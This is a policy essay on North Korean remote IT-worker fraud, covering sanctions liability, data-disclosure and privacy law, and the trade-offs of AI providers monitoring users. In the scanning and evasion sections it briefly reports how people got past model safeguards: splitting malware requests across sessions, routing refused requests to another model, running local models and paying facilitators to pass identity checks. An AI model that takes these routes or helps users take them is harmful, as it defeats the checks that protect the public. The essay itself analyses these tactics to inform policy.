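UN Security Council Resolution 2397 requires governments, not companies, to send North Korean workers home. This duty is easier to apply to on-site workers than to remote ones, because if a US company employs a North Korean programmer living in China, only China can send the programmer home. Employers' own duties come from national law. The July 2026 alert on the FBI website names Japan, the United States and South Korea among the countries where hiring and paying these workers may be illegal.

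The US North Korea Sanctions Regulations, which OFAC enforces, block the property of the North Korean government and its ruling party. They also block the property of people and organisations on OFAC's sanctions list, and of any entity at least half owned by blocked persons. An American company holding any of this property must freeze it. The regulations also ban exports of goods, services and technology to North Korea, and imports from it.

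An employer can break these rules even if the worker isn't on a sanctions list. The North Korean state takes most of the worker's pay, so it probably has an interest in the salary. Mondo, an Italian company, was liable for paying SEK, a North Korean state company, through American banks, because it caused the banks to deal with the North Korean government. McGuireWoods notes that the payments apparently stopped in November 2021, a month before OFAC added SEK to its sanctions list. Unlike a deceived employer, Mondo knew that its supplier was North Korean.

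The US Treasury Department warned in March 2026 that OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, so a company can be liable for a payment it didn't know was prohibited. For criminal liability, prosecutors must prove a wilful violation. The EU's North Korea regulation is more lenient than the American civil rule because it protects people who didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching it.

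There appears to be no public record of a penalty against a deceived employer. In June 2026 Skadden wrote that neither the Justice Department nor OFAC had brought a case against a company that hired these workers inadvertently, and that officials had described such companies as victims. Skadden still warned that companies with poor compliance programmes could face criminal liability. Prosecutors would have to prove wilfulness, so this seems likely only if a company ignored strong evidence or kept paying a worker after it learned the truth. Baker McKenzie also warns that unwitting employers may be liable. But officials have good reason not to penalise them, because employers who expected a fine would be less willing to report a worker to the FBI.

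Once an employer discovers the fraud, state law may require it to pay final wages promptly, even though sanctions law generally forbids the payment. Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, suggest taking legal advice before paying anything more and consider freezing the money or placing it in escrow. They also warn that a worker may use wage law as leverage, or present an extortion demand as a request for severance pay. If the wages are blocked property, the employer must report them to OFAC.

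### The designations of 2026

In March 2026 OFAC designated six people and two companies for their part in the scheme. The main company was Amnokgang, a North Korean business that manages teams of IT workers abroad. OFAC also designated Nguyen Quang Viet and the currency business he runs in Vietnam. He had converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans in two years, including earnings from Amnokgang's workers. Two of the others had helped Kim Se Un open bank accounts. Kim, a procurement agent for North Korea's nuclear programme, was already under US sanctions.

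The remaining three designations concerned a team of freelancers in Boten, Laos. OFAC listed the team's leader, Yun Song Guk, along with a man who had exchanged several dozen payments with Yun, worth more than $70,000 in total, and another who had helped Yun arrange freelance contracts. OFAC can evidently designate a person for helping a single team, even when the sums are small for a national sanctions programme, without showing that the person directly supported the weapons programme.

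OFAC designated another ten people and one entity on 28 October 2026. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reports that one of the Russians on the list, Ilya Boykov, had allegedly exchanged about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for Amnokgang since 2024, some of it before Amnokgang was itself designated. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026) reports OFAC's statement that the targeted networks had used AI tools. In that statement, OFAC didn't name any tool or accuse a model provider of breaking the law.

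Designations help banks and cryptocurrency firms more than employers. A bank can freeze Nguyen's accounts, but a worker who applies as a software architect from Florida won't give a name that appears on OFAC's list. Checking payment details is more useful because OFAC also lists some cryptocurrency wallet addresses.

### Is access to a language model a service?

The sanctions bar Americans from providing services, as well as money, to a blocked person or for that person's benefit, and there is no general exception for free services. Letting someone use ChatGPT or Claude almost certainly counts as a service. If the user works for a North Korean state body, the provider may be violating the sanctions even if the account is free and the user is in China.

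American sanctions law exempts information and informational materials, such as books and films. A provider's argument that this exemption covers a model's answers looks weak, because OFAC's regulations exclude material that doesn't yet exist when the transaction takes place, and a model generates each answer on request. No public case appears to have tested the argument, and OFAC doesn't appear to have penalised a model provider for serving North Korean IT workers.

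Once a provider concludes that a user is a North Korean worker, it has little choice but to close the account. Investigators might learn more by watching the user for another month, but the provider would then be knowingly serving them, and it would need the government to grant it legal protection first.

### When location data counts as reason to know

OFAC's settlements with online financial firms are the best guide to what it expects from a provider that holds location data. In each case below, the company had data showing that customers were in sanctioned places and failed to act on it.

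| Company | Data it held | Apparent violations | Value of transactions | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo, cryptocurrency wallets (2020) | IP addresses from logins | 183 | $9,127.79 | $98,830 |
| BitPay, cryptocurrency payments (2021) | Buyers' contact details and, later, IP addresses | 2,102 | About $129,000 | $507,375 |
| TradeStation, share trading (2026) | IP addresses, which its blocking tools failed to check properly | 481 | $4,442,645 | $1,110,661 |

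BitGo recorded the IP addresses to protect accounts from intruders. It let people open an account with only a name and email address, and later asked new customers which country they were in but generally took their word for it. OFAC (2020) concluded that the login records gave BitGo "reason to know" that some customers were in Iran, Syria and other sanctioned places. It didn't matter that BitGo had collected the records for another purpose. (The release gives the settlement as $98,830 in its headline but $93,830 in its discussion of the penalty.)

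The BitPay case is closer to the IT worker scheme because some of the users were apparently in North Korea. BitPay, which processed cryptocurrency payments for merchants, checked the merchants against the sanctions list but didn't properly check where their buyers were. According to OFAC (2021), BitPay sometimes received a buyer's name, address, email address and phone number, and only began collecting IP addresses in November 2017. The apparent violations had started more than four years earlier, so the case also concerned the other buyer information. OFAC told other firms to screen "all available information", including location data about their customers' customers.

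TradeStation had a firewall that was supposed to reject connections from sanctioned countries, and a second tool that checked users' IP addresses when they logged in. OFAC (2026) describes how both failed for the mobile app. An employee switched off the firewall rule for an update in June 2021 and forgot to switch it back on. The second tool had not worked on the app since 2018, because new software made it read the IP address of a server in the United States instead of the user's. A daily alert about blocked logins then stopped when a subscription lapsed, and nobody acted on the missing alerts for eight months. TradeStation earned less than $2,000 from the trades and paid more than 500 times that amount to settle.

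Because civil liability is strict, OFAC can establish a violation without showing that a company had "reason to know" about it. In BitGo's case, reason to know was one of the aggravating factors that OFAC weighed in setting the settlement amount. K2 Integrity makes a similar point about a later settlement with the cryptocurrency company Exodus, whose staff knew they were serving users in Iran. Such direct knowledge usually makes a case more serious, but OFAC doesn't require it. DLA Piper (2026) reports that in a settlement with ShapeShift, another cryptocurrency firm, OFAC again treated IP data as actual or constructive knowledge of where users were.

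The penalty calculations show why even small accounts could matter to a model provider. BitGo faced a legal maximum of more than $53 million, but OFAC started from $183,000, or $1,000 per transaction, because it judged the case "non-egregious" and BitGo hadn't reported itself. TradeStation had reported itself, so OFAC started from half the value of its trades and then halved that. Suppose a provider sold 100 North Korean workers a $20 monthly subscription for a year and OFAC counted each payment as a violation. At BitGo's rate, the starting penalty would be $1.2 million on sales of $24,000.

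These settlements would apply most clearly to a user who connects to a model from a North Korean IP address, but most IT workers don't. If a worker in Shenyang uses a VPN that shows an address in Texas, the provider has no location data pointing to North Korea, and even a Chinese address would be weak evidence. Dechert's *OFAC Action Against BitPay, Inc. Demonstrates Focus on Digital Currency Industry* acknowledges that people can hide their location with proxy servers, but concludes that OFAC still expects companies with IP data to screen it. In the TradeStation release, OFAC included VPN detection among the controls that firms may need, but this isn't a duty to block every VPN user.

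It is less clear whether the contents of prompts can give a provider reason to know. If a user uploads a spreadsheet of a team's earnings that names the team's North Korean parent company, the provider holds far better evidence than an IP address. "All available information", read literally, would include that file. But BitPay had failed to check addresses and similar details on invoices, which a simple program can compare with a list of countries, whereas finding the spreadsheet would mean analysing every user's conversations. OFAC hasn't published a case that goes that far.

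A provider's position also depends on whether it deals with the user directly. If the user comes through another firm's résumé service, the provider may never receive the user's real address, whereas TradeStation could have obtained it. The résumé service would then be better able to screen the user.

### Collecting more or keeping less

The settlements give companies a reason to avoid holding data they don't intend to check. Kelley Drye's *Recent OFAC Settlement Highlights Need to Consider IP Address Geolocation Data* groups BitGo's case with others, including Amazon's, in which companies failed to use all the data they had collected. If BitGo had deleted its login records, OFAC would have had less evidence that the company should have known where its customers were.

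Deleting records is a limited defence, because the transactions would still be violations and OFAC could treat the lack of any location check as carelessness. As part of its remedies, BitPay instead began requiring photo identification and a selfie from buyers paying invoices of $3,000 or more, and OFAC counted this in its favour. A model provider that wanted to lower its risk might do the same, but it would then hold identity documents for many honest users.

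An intermediate option is for a provider to check the IP address when a user connects, block the connection if necessary and delete the address soon afterwards. This would deal with the failure in the BitGo case without creating a long record of each user's movements. It would do little to find workers who use VPNs, because investigators need to compare accounts over time to find them.

### What providers choose to forbid

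Some restrictions that providers place on users come from company policy, not sanctions law. Sanctions on North Korea require an American provider to keep its service out of that country, but they don't require Anthropic to withhold Claude from ordinary users in China. An office worker in Shanghai who gets around Anthropic's regional restriction breaks the company's terms but doesn't become a sanctioned person. A North Korean team working from a country where the provider sells subscriptions would comply with the regional policy, but the provider would breach the sanctions by serving it.

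Usage policies give providers a simpler ground for acting against the scheme, because a ban for fraud doesn't depend on the user's nationality. The ban also doesn't imply that the provider has identified blocked property or has anything to report to OFAC. Usage policies don't legally require providers to search for fraud, and providers can change them.

### What a provider may disclose under US law

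The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies may reveal about people who use their communication or data-processing services. It distinguishes the contents of communications from records about the account, such as the customer's name and IP addresses. The table shows the main rules on voluntary disclosure that could matter in an employment fraud case, assuming the Act covers the service.

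| Information | To a US government agency | To an employer or another private company |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and uploaded files | With consent; to protect the provider's own rights or property; in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury; or, for law enforcement, if the provider came across evidence of a crime inadvertently | With consent, or to protect the provider's own rights or property |
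| Account records | With consent; to protect the provider's own rights or property; or in an emergency of the same kind | Generally allowed |

Under the rule on account records, OpenAI could tell Anthropic or a deceived employer which IP address a persona used, but it would need an exception to volunteer the same address to the FBI. Other laws and the provider's own privacy promises may still restrict what it tells a private company.

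The exceptions fit employment fraud poorly. A false résumé doesn't put anyone in danger of death, although the threats of violence that the FBI described in October 2026 might. A provider can protect itself against stolen payment cards or abuse of its accounts, but it is harder to argue that its own property is at risk when the victim is another organization. The exception for evidence of a crime covers contents that the provider obtained inadvertently. A plan that a technician finds by chance while repairing a fault would fit that description better than evidence found by a team that searches for fraudulent workers.

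How the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled. Congress wrote it for services such as email, which carry messages between people. The recipient of a message may consent to its disclosure, so a provider could argue that it is the recipient of a user's prompt and may consent to disclosing it. A user could answer that a prompt is more like a file sent to an outside company for processing, which the Act can also protect. That protection is weaker if the user has allowed the company to use the file for other purposes, such as training its models.

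Investigators can still demand information that a provider can't volunteer. They can usually get basic account records with a subpoena, but they need a court order for more detailed records and normally need a warrant for the contents of conversations. A provider can also publish a description of a team's methods that doesn't identify any user.

Employers have more freedom than providers under this Act. Its limits on voluntary disclosure apply to services offered to the public, so they don't normally stop a company from giving the FBI evidence from its own laptops or email system.

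### The information-sharing law that may expire

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these obstacles. It allows but does not require companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government, even when other laws would prohibit it, and protects them from lawsuits if they follow its rules. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

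In the IT worker scheme, the Act clearly covers a web address that delivers malware, and probably covers the address of a laptop farm if workers use it to get into company systems without permission. A collection of invented résumés is more doubtful, because the Act is about threats to computer systems and the data on them, not fraud in general. It also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. A provider whose only evidence was an account making false résumés would therefore be taking a risk by relying on the Act.

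The protections are due to end on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035. Business groups are trying to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The renewal is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

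As of early December, Congress had not announced another extension. If the Act lapses, companies can still share what other laws allow, but they will lose its protection from lawsuits and its power to override laws such as the Stored Communications Act. Their lawyers will probably approve fewer disclosures.

### Limits under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to providers based in the EU and to foreign ones that offer services there. It covers prompts, account details and IP addresses that relate to an identifiable person. In a stolen-identity case, some of that information is about the victim, who has rights over it too.

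Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, including sharing it. Fraud prevention counts as a legitimate interest, but the company must show that the use is necessary and that the person's own interests don't outweigh it. An American sanctions rule doesn't qualify as a "legal obligation", because the obligation must come from EU law or the law of an EU member state. The EU's own sanctions on North Korea can qualify.

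Several other limits affect the search for fraudulent workers:

- A company should collect only what it needs and delete it when the need ends, so it can't keep every conversation in case one later proves useful.
- Private organisations need specific authority in EU or national law to handle data about criminal offences, which makes a shared blacklist of suspected fraudsters risky.
- Face recognition used to identify someone involves biometric data, which has extra protection.
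- A person generally has the right not to have a purely automated system make a decision with serious effects, such as rejecting a job application. There are exceptions, but they come with safeguards such as human review.
- Sending data to the United States requires a recognised transfer arrangement or an exception. An order from an American agency isn't enough on its own.

None of this prevents a European provider from banning a fraudulent account or reporting a specific crime, but it makes routine sharing of data on large sets of suspicious accounts much harder to justify. A provider with customers on both continents may also have to handle the same evidence under two sets of rules.

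### Why an employer can't simply demand a US passport

The FBI has suggested requiring a US passport to make false applications harder. An employer that followed this advice literally could break US employment law.

Every US employer must complete Form I-9 for each new employee to confirm the person's identity and right to work. The employee chooses which accepted documents to show, such as a US passport or permanent resident card alone, or a driving licence together with a Social Security card. The employer must accept documents that reasonably appear to be genuine and to belong to the person presenting them. Asking for more or different documents is illegal if the employer does it to discriminate by citizenship or national origin.

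A passport requirement would exclude permanent residents, refugees and other non-citizens who are allowed to work, as well as citizens who have never applied for a passport. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bars employers with at least four staff from rejecting citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars national-origin discrimination by employers with at least 15 staff, and the immigration act bars it by most smaller employers. Welling and colleagues therefore advise against "U.S. citizen only" rules with no legal basis, and against demanding extra documents or rechecking existing employees' papers without a legally recognised reason.

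Some jobs require citizenship under a law or government contract, and employers can insist on proof for those jobs. This exception is narrower than many companies assume. For example, U.S. rules on military technology let permanent residents and refugees, as well as citizens, handle controlled data.

Demanding passports only from applicants with Korean names or accents would be worse, because it would single people out by apparent national origin. It would also miss a facilitator who shows a genuine American passport. E-Verify, which the FBI also suggests, is easier to use lawfully, but employers can't use it to screen applicants before making an offer. E-Verify compares a new employee's details with government records, so a stolen identity with valid details may pass.

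Employers have safer ways to make fraud harder. Welling and colleagues recommend applying the same checks to everyone in similar roles, such as a live interview with government photo ID, reference checks using contact details the employer finds independently, and laptop delivery that requires the recipient to show ID. An employer enrolled in E-Verify can also inspect I-9 documents over live video. If the face on the screen doesn't match the photograph, the employer has a lawful reason to question the document, whatever the person's nationality. If an existing employee's laptop has remote-control hardware attached, the employer can likewise suspend that person while it investigates, provided it would treat any other employee the same way on the same evidence.

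## What does monitoring by providers cost in privacy, and what does it gain?

Sanctions law gives an American provider reason to act on what it knows about its users, but OFAC hasn't specified how thoroughly it must check them. A provider could do as little as compare new accounts with a list of known email addresses, or as much as require a passport from every user. The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most intrusive.

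| Measure | What it could add against the scheme | Whom it exposes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match known indicators | Finds reused email addresses, cards and wallets | People who share an identifier with a team | Teams replace their identifiers |
| Use sign-up and location data | Links accounts that look separate | Everyone with an account, but not what they write | VPNs and resellers hide the user |
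| Scan conversations automatically | Finds telling combinations of requests | Everyone who writes to the model | The requests resemble honest work |
| Have people review flagged conversations | Corrects some of the software's mistakes | Flagged users, most of them honest | Reviewers can't see whether a job is real |
| Keep conversations longer | Lets investigators reconstruct a placement after a late tip | Everyone, including people who delete their chats | Teams switch accounts or providers |
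| Check everyone's identity documents and screen names against watchlists | Makes each new account harder to open | Everyone, including their faces and documents | Facilitators pass, and false names match no list |
| Report suspicious users to government routinely | Lets agencies add payroll and seizure records | Everyone reported, probably without their knowledge | False reports swamp the true ones |

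### Checking identifiers and locations

Matching indicators intrudes little on privacy because software only checks a list for an email address or card number that the provider already holds, and nobody reads a conversation. The honest people it could wrongly flag are those who share an identifier with a fraud team, such as a victim of identity theft or another customer of the same VPN.

Location records reveal more, because a few months of IP addresses can show when someone is at home, at work or abroad. Location checks can also make ordinary caution look suspicious. A researcher whom Anthropic investigated over work on bird flu had used a privacy-focused email service and connected through a rented American server, but a journalist hiding from a hostile government might do the same.

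### Scanning conversations

Software that scans conversations could detect someone using one account to write career histories for several people and then to ask for excuses for a foreign login. But it has to process every other user's conversations to find that account.

Scanning works best when a request looks harmful by itself. When an Iranian hacker asked Claude for help with malware, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the hacker split the work into small tasks across several sessions. A fraudulent IT worker's requests look harmless even when they aren't split up.

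Anthropic built a tool called Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, drops groups with too few people, and gives each remaining group a title and description. A further check removes descriptions that could still identify somebody. Analysts see topics, such as writing cover letters, and how common each one is.

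Clio could reveal a kind of misuse that nobody had thought to search for. If many people began asking how to explain a foreign login to an employer, an analyst might notice the new topic without opening any chats. But Clio groups conversations by content, so its summaries wouldn't show that one account had written résumés for six people. A small fraud team might also have too few conversations to meet the minimum group size, or its cover letters might be grouped with many honest ones.

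An investigator has to trace a suspicious group to the accounts behind it before acting on it. Anthropic evidently can do this, because it used Clio to find the Russian-speaking malware developer. Clio reduces the number of conversations that staff need to read, but it doesn't make users anonymous to Anthropic. How well it protects their privacy depends on who may look up the accounts, and for what reasons.

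### When people read the conversations

A human reviewer can recognise a novelist or careers adviser whom the software has mistaken for a fraudster. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described one human review in a letter to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account for breaking the company's usage policy. After human review, OpenAI banned the account but saw no credible and imminent plan that would justify telling the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Canadian police allege the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026.

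OpenAI has made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today. The change might prevent a killing, but police will probably also hear about more people who would never have hurt anyone. Keeping a banned user out also proved hard in this case. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, yet it found the suspect's second account only after the suspect's name became public.

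Reviewing suspected employment fraud could be more intrusive than reviewing a threat of violence. A few lines may be enough to identify a threat, but a reviewer might have to read weeks of a user's conversations to decide whether a set of job applications belongs to one honest person.

Providers can at least control who reads conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the rules for business customers' conversations with its most capable models. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when software has flagged possible harm, and each access goes into a log the reviewers can't alter. These controls discourage snooping by staff, but a reviewer can still reach the wrong conclusion.

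### How long the record lasts

The next table compares the main retention periods in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The Claude figure for incognito chats comes from Anthropic's rules for business products.

| Type of conversation | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | Until the user deletes it or an organisation's own rule removes it | Generally until the user deletes it |
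| Deleted | Up to 30 days, with security and legal exceptions | Up to 30 days, with similar exceptions |
| Temporary or incognito | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business products, unless flagged |
| Flagged for breaking the rules | No fixed period given | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for the safety scores |

If users let Anthropic train its models on their chats, it may keep a version of those chats without identifying details for up to five years. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't delete files that ChatGPT has saved separately, so a jobseeker could delete a chat about a résumé and leave the résumé itself in storage.

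A mistaken flag is more serious when the record lasts for years. At Anthropic, a score marking someone as a likely fraudster could be kept for up to five years after the flagged conversation is deleted. If the user challenged the score during that time, both the user and the reviewer might have no text to check it against.

Anthropic has also reduced the number of customers who can avoid retention altogether. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept prompts and answers for 30 days when businesses use its most capable models, the "Mythos-class" models, even if those businesses have zero data retention for other models. Anthropic says this is because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, someone trying to defeat the model's safeguards may send hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt.

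The same reasoning applies to IT workers, since a single résumé shows little. But the new rule would help catch few of them. It changes nothing for personal accounts, where Anthropic already stored conversations, and writing a cover letter doesn't require a Mythos-class model. A worker using another company's service with zero data retention could choose a weaker Claude model and still leave no stored conversations.

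Keeping everyone's deleted chats for a year would help more in cases that begin with a late tip. If an employer reported a worker in June, the provider could still look at the interview questions from January. But this would also override the choice of every honest user who had deleted a chat.

### Asking for identity documents

Some Claude users already have to prove who they are. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask for proof of identity when someone uses certain features, during routine checks, or for safety and legal reasons. The user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona Identities, a San Francisco company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or train models on them.

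The system also turns the selfie into a template of the user's facial geometry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. If the template is stolen, the user can't replace their face as they could replace a stolen passport.

OpenAI also uses Persona to check new sign-ups against sanctions lists. In an undated marketing case study, Persona says that OpenAI thought it excessive to ask everyone for government ID and chose this screening instead. OpenAI can still ask for further proof or order a manual review. The screening takes 18 milliseconds, so most people never notice it. OpenAI also worried about false matches, and adjusting the matching rules cut hits by more than 40%.

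Screening names does almost nothing against an IT worker who signs up under someone else's name or an invented one. A document check is harder to pass, but it creates a collection of documents that thieves want. In 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat service Discord, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026). Discord had collected the IDs to check ages, and said the attackers had broken into an outside contractor, 5CA. Stolen ID images would be especially useful to people who build false identities.

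### The Persona dispute

On 16 February 2026, a security researcher who writes as celeste and two colleagues published an investigation of Persona. They had found almost 2,500 files of readable source code on a Persona website intended for government customers. The code covered 269 kinds of check. Some compared a selfie with pictures of politicians and other public figures, and others searched for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. The code also included forms for reporting suspicious activity to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office.

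The researchers also found a web address, "openai-watchlistdb", on Persona's domain. Public records of website security certificates show that it had been in use since November 2023. *the watchers, pt. 2* (celeste, 2026) says this was 18 months before OpenAI told users about any identity checks.

Some readers concluded from the code and the address that Persona was comparing ChatGPT users' faces with watchlists and sending their details to the government. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI’s KYC Partner Persona Faces Allegations of Sharing User Crypto Data* repeated an allegation that the details included cryptocurrency wallet addresses. DL News noted that it was unclear what would trigger the wallet screening or whether OpenAI's users knew about it.

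Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, replied to celeste in emails that both sides agreed to make public. He said that OpenAI's service compares only a name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, has no code for analysing faces, and stores none of the data it receives. He also said that Persona sends no OpenAI data to FinCEN, and that the reporting forms are for banks and similar firms, which file with their own credentials. OpenAI lets Persona keep data for up to one year, which presumably applies to identity checks, since Song says the name screening stores nothing.

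Persona admitted the exposure but disputed its importance. In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), the company's director of security, explains that an engineer had left the readable code on a test site that held no customer data. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the investigation. Harris also points out that anyone who opens Persona's website already downloads the same code in a less readable form. Persona later told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026).

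OpenAI does not appear to have answered the allegations publicly.

Certificate records and Persona's own marketing are strong evidence that OpenAI screens people's names. There is no good evidence that it compares their faces with watchlists. The code serves many customers, so it can't show which features OpenAI has switched on. Song's denials are specific enough for an audit to test, but nobody outside OpenAI and Persona has checked them. By celeste's count, Persona fully answered six of the researchers' 18 questions. It hadn't said, for example, whether police can obtain the records of people the screening rejects.

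Song also revealed that more than 99% of the name matches Persona's customers get from watchlists and lists of politically exposed people are false, and that just 20 entries cause over 40% of the false matches. Someone who shares a name with one of those 20 may have trouble at every company that uses the lists. Persona offers face comparison to clear such people, with their consent, so someone the software wrongly matched can end up giving Persona more data to correct the mistake.

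### Reporting users to the government

Banks routinely report suspicious payments to governments, but no major model provider appears to do the same for suspected employment fraud. OpenAI says it gives governments the user data they request only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI and Anthropic also share findings from selected investigations with authorities.

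Routine reports could help because an agency can combine them with evidence that providers lack, such as payroll records and seized laptops. But so few of a provider's users commit this fraud that most reports would concern honest people. American law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. If Congress applied the same rule to providers, a jobseeker could have a government file because a provider misread a cover letter, and never find out. Congress would probably have to change the disclosure rules before providers could send routine reports.

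### The case for monitoring

Supporters of monitoring can point out that the workers' pay helps to fund nuclear weapons and missiles. According to the July 2026 alert on the FBI's website, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has highlighted the scheme in its work on the financing of weapons. Many users might accept a small loss of privacy if it kept substantial sums from a weapons programme.

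No one has published an estimate of how much money provider monitoring has kept from the scheme. To cut the scheme's estimated 2024 revenue by 1%, monitoring would have to prevent roughly 340 to 770 months of pay at $125,000 a year, the salary in one job offer that Flare recovered. Closing a worker's ChatGPT account stops their salary only if they can't do the job without the account or someone also warns the employer.

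A better argument for monitoring is that providers see things no one else does, such as a fraud team's draft advertisement for laptop hosts. Anthropic made this argument about biological research in September 2026, saying that providers were gaining a view of threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack".

Anthropic found scientists using Claude for research that could lead to vaccines or to more dangerous viruses. It concluded that software couldn't reliably tell good intentions from bad by reading the requests. It argued that a provider can offer such help safely only if it knows something about the user and their institution, and keeps enough data to recognise misuse.

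Part of this argument applies to employment fraud, where the requests also look legitimate and the evidence builds up over time. But one success with a dangerous virus could kill a great many people, which is far worse than the money and data an employer loses to one more fraudulent programmer. Anthropic also wanted to reserve its most dangerous biological capabilities for vetted users. The fraud relies on résumé writing, translation and ordinary programming, and a provider can't reserve those for vetted users without shutting out most of its customers.

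### The case against monitoring

Jobseekers may tell a chatbot things they would hide from an employer. They may ask how to explain a year lost to depression, whether to mention a criminal conviction, or which jobs their visa allows. The résumé they share links these details to their name and address. In *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*, Gross (2026) writes that she still tells Claude things she wouldn't say aloud, even though she used to audit online platforms and knows how to read a privacy policy.

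Scanning covers all these people to find a few thousand fraudsters at most. It can also cover people who never chose the provider. When the Chinese company Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic received an engineer's internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Anthropic then described the engineer in a public report, without naming them.

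Supporters could reply that an automated scan for fraud is less intrusive than a person reading the conversation, and that the model has to process the text anyway to answer it. That is fair as long as nothing happens after the scan. The privacy loss becomes much greater when a match sends the conversation to a reviewer, extends its storage to two years or puts the user's name in a report.

Privacy scholars also worry about what happens to stored data later. Daniel Solove, an American law professor, uses the term "secondary use" for when information collected for one purpose is used for an unrelated one without the person's consent. ChatGPT users, such as people who had asked for help with a cover letter, have already experienced something close to this because of a lawsuit in which they had no part. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve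 chats it would otherwise have deleted, Gross reports. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but in January 2026 another judge upheld an order to hand over chat logs.

A related objection is that a scanning system built for one purpose can be used for others. When Apple planned in 2021 to search iPhone users' photographs for images of child abuse, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, warned that governments would press Apple to search for other material once the system existed. Apple later dropped the plan. Providers already scan conversations for several kinds of misuse, so the question for them is what else to scan for. A classifier that finds people hiding their nationality from an employer could also find undocumented migrants, and a government might ask the provider to identify them.

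The Rage, a publication critical of financial surveillance, treats the Persona affair as part of the spread of identity checks under child-safety laws. It objects to people having to identify themselves to use the internet at all, more than to any one check. Someone leaving a violent partner or worried about an illness may be willing to ask questions only from an anonymous account.

### Paid helpers and local models

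Both sides have to deal with the ways a determined team can avoid monitoring. Anthropic requires a physical document and a live selfie, which should stop a worker who has only an image of somebody else's document but won't stop one who pays an American to "verify fraudulent identities", a service the FBI listed in October 2026.

A banned user can also run a model on their own computer. There is no public evidence that IT workers have done this in large numbers, but other banned users had prepared ways to work without Claude. A weapons team in Yemen had built simulation software that didn't need it. According to Anthropic, the developer of the platform for biologists had set it up so that requests Claude refused went to a competitor's model.

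These ways of avoiding monitoring weaken the case for the most intrusive measures. The teams best able to hire facilitators and set up local models are probably the ones that earn the most, so strict checks would mainly catch less capable teams. Honest users would find the loss of privacy harder to avoid, since few of them will set up a local model just to keep a cover letter private.

Monitoring can still be useful, because the ways around it have drawbacks. A facilitator wants payment and may later talk to the police, and a local model takes some effort to install and may write worse English. Many workers also don't seem to take simple precautions. The users in OpenAI's 2025 cases did much of the scheme's paperwork in ordinary ChatGPT accounts. A measure that takes little effort and catches careless teams can be worthwhile even if careful teams avoid it, as long as it exposes few honest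 people.

### Testing two proposals

European courts often use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may interfere with a right. They consider whether the measure works, whether it is needed, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. Companies aren't bound by the test in the same way, but it is useful for comparing two proposals at opposite ends of the table.

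In the first proposal, providers, hiring platforms and payment firms would share indicators from confirmed cases.

- **Effective:** Partly. Reported indicators let Anthropic ban two of the Contagious Interview hackers' accounts before they sent a prompt. Sharing would miss teams that change everything between accounts.
- **Necessary:** Yes. A payment wallet that one company has tied to the scheme means nothing to another company that has never heard of it.
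- **Least intrusive:** It can be. Companies could share wallets and email addresses without sharing conversations or victims' names, attach an expiry date to each indicator, and treat a match as a reason to investigate.
- **Worth the cost:** Probably. The gain may be modest, but the companies would disclose little about anyone outside the case.

Companies could reduce the exposure further by exchanging hashes, or scrambled versions, of identifiers, so that each learns only which entries match its own records. This works poorly for IP addresses because there are only about four billion of the older IPv4 type, and a computer can hash them all and look for the match. Email addresses are harder to recover, though someone with a long list of real addresses could test each one.

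The second proposal would require an identity document from every user of a language model.

- **Effective:** Weakly. It would stop workers who have only invented names, until they found a facilitator, a reseller or a local model.
- **Necessary:** No one has shown that it is. Providers can already ask for identification when an account looks suspicious, and they haven't published evidence that this fails for lack of a universal rule.
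- **Least intrusive:** No. Checking only suspicious accounts would expose far fewer people, and OpenAI itself reportedly considered universal checks excessive.
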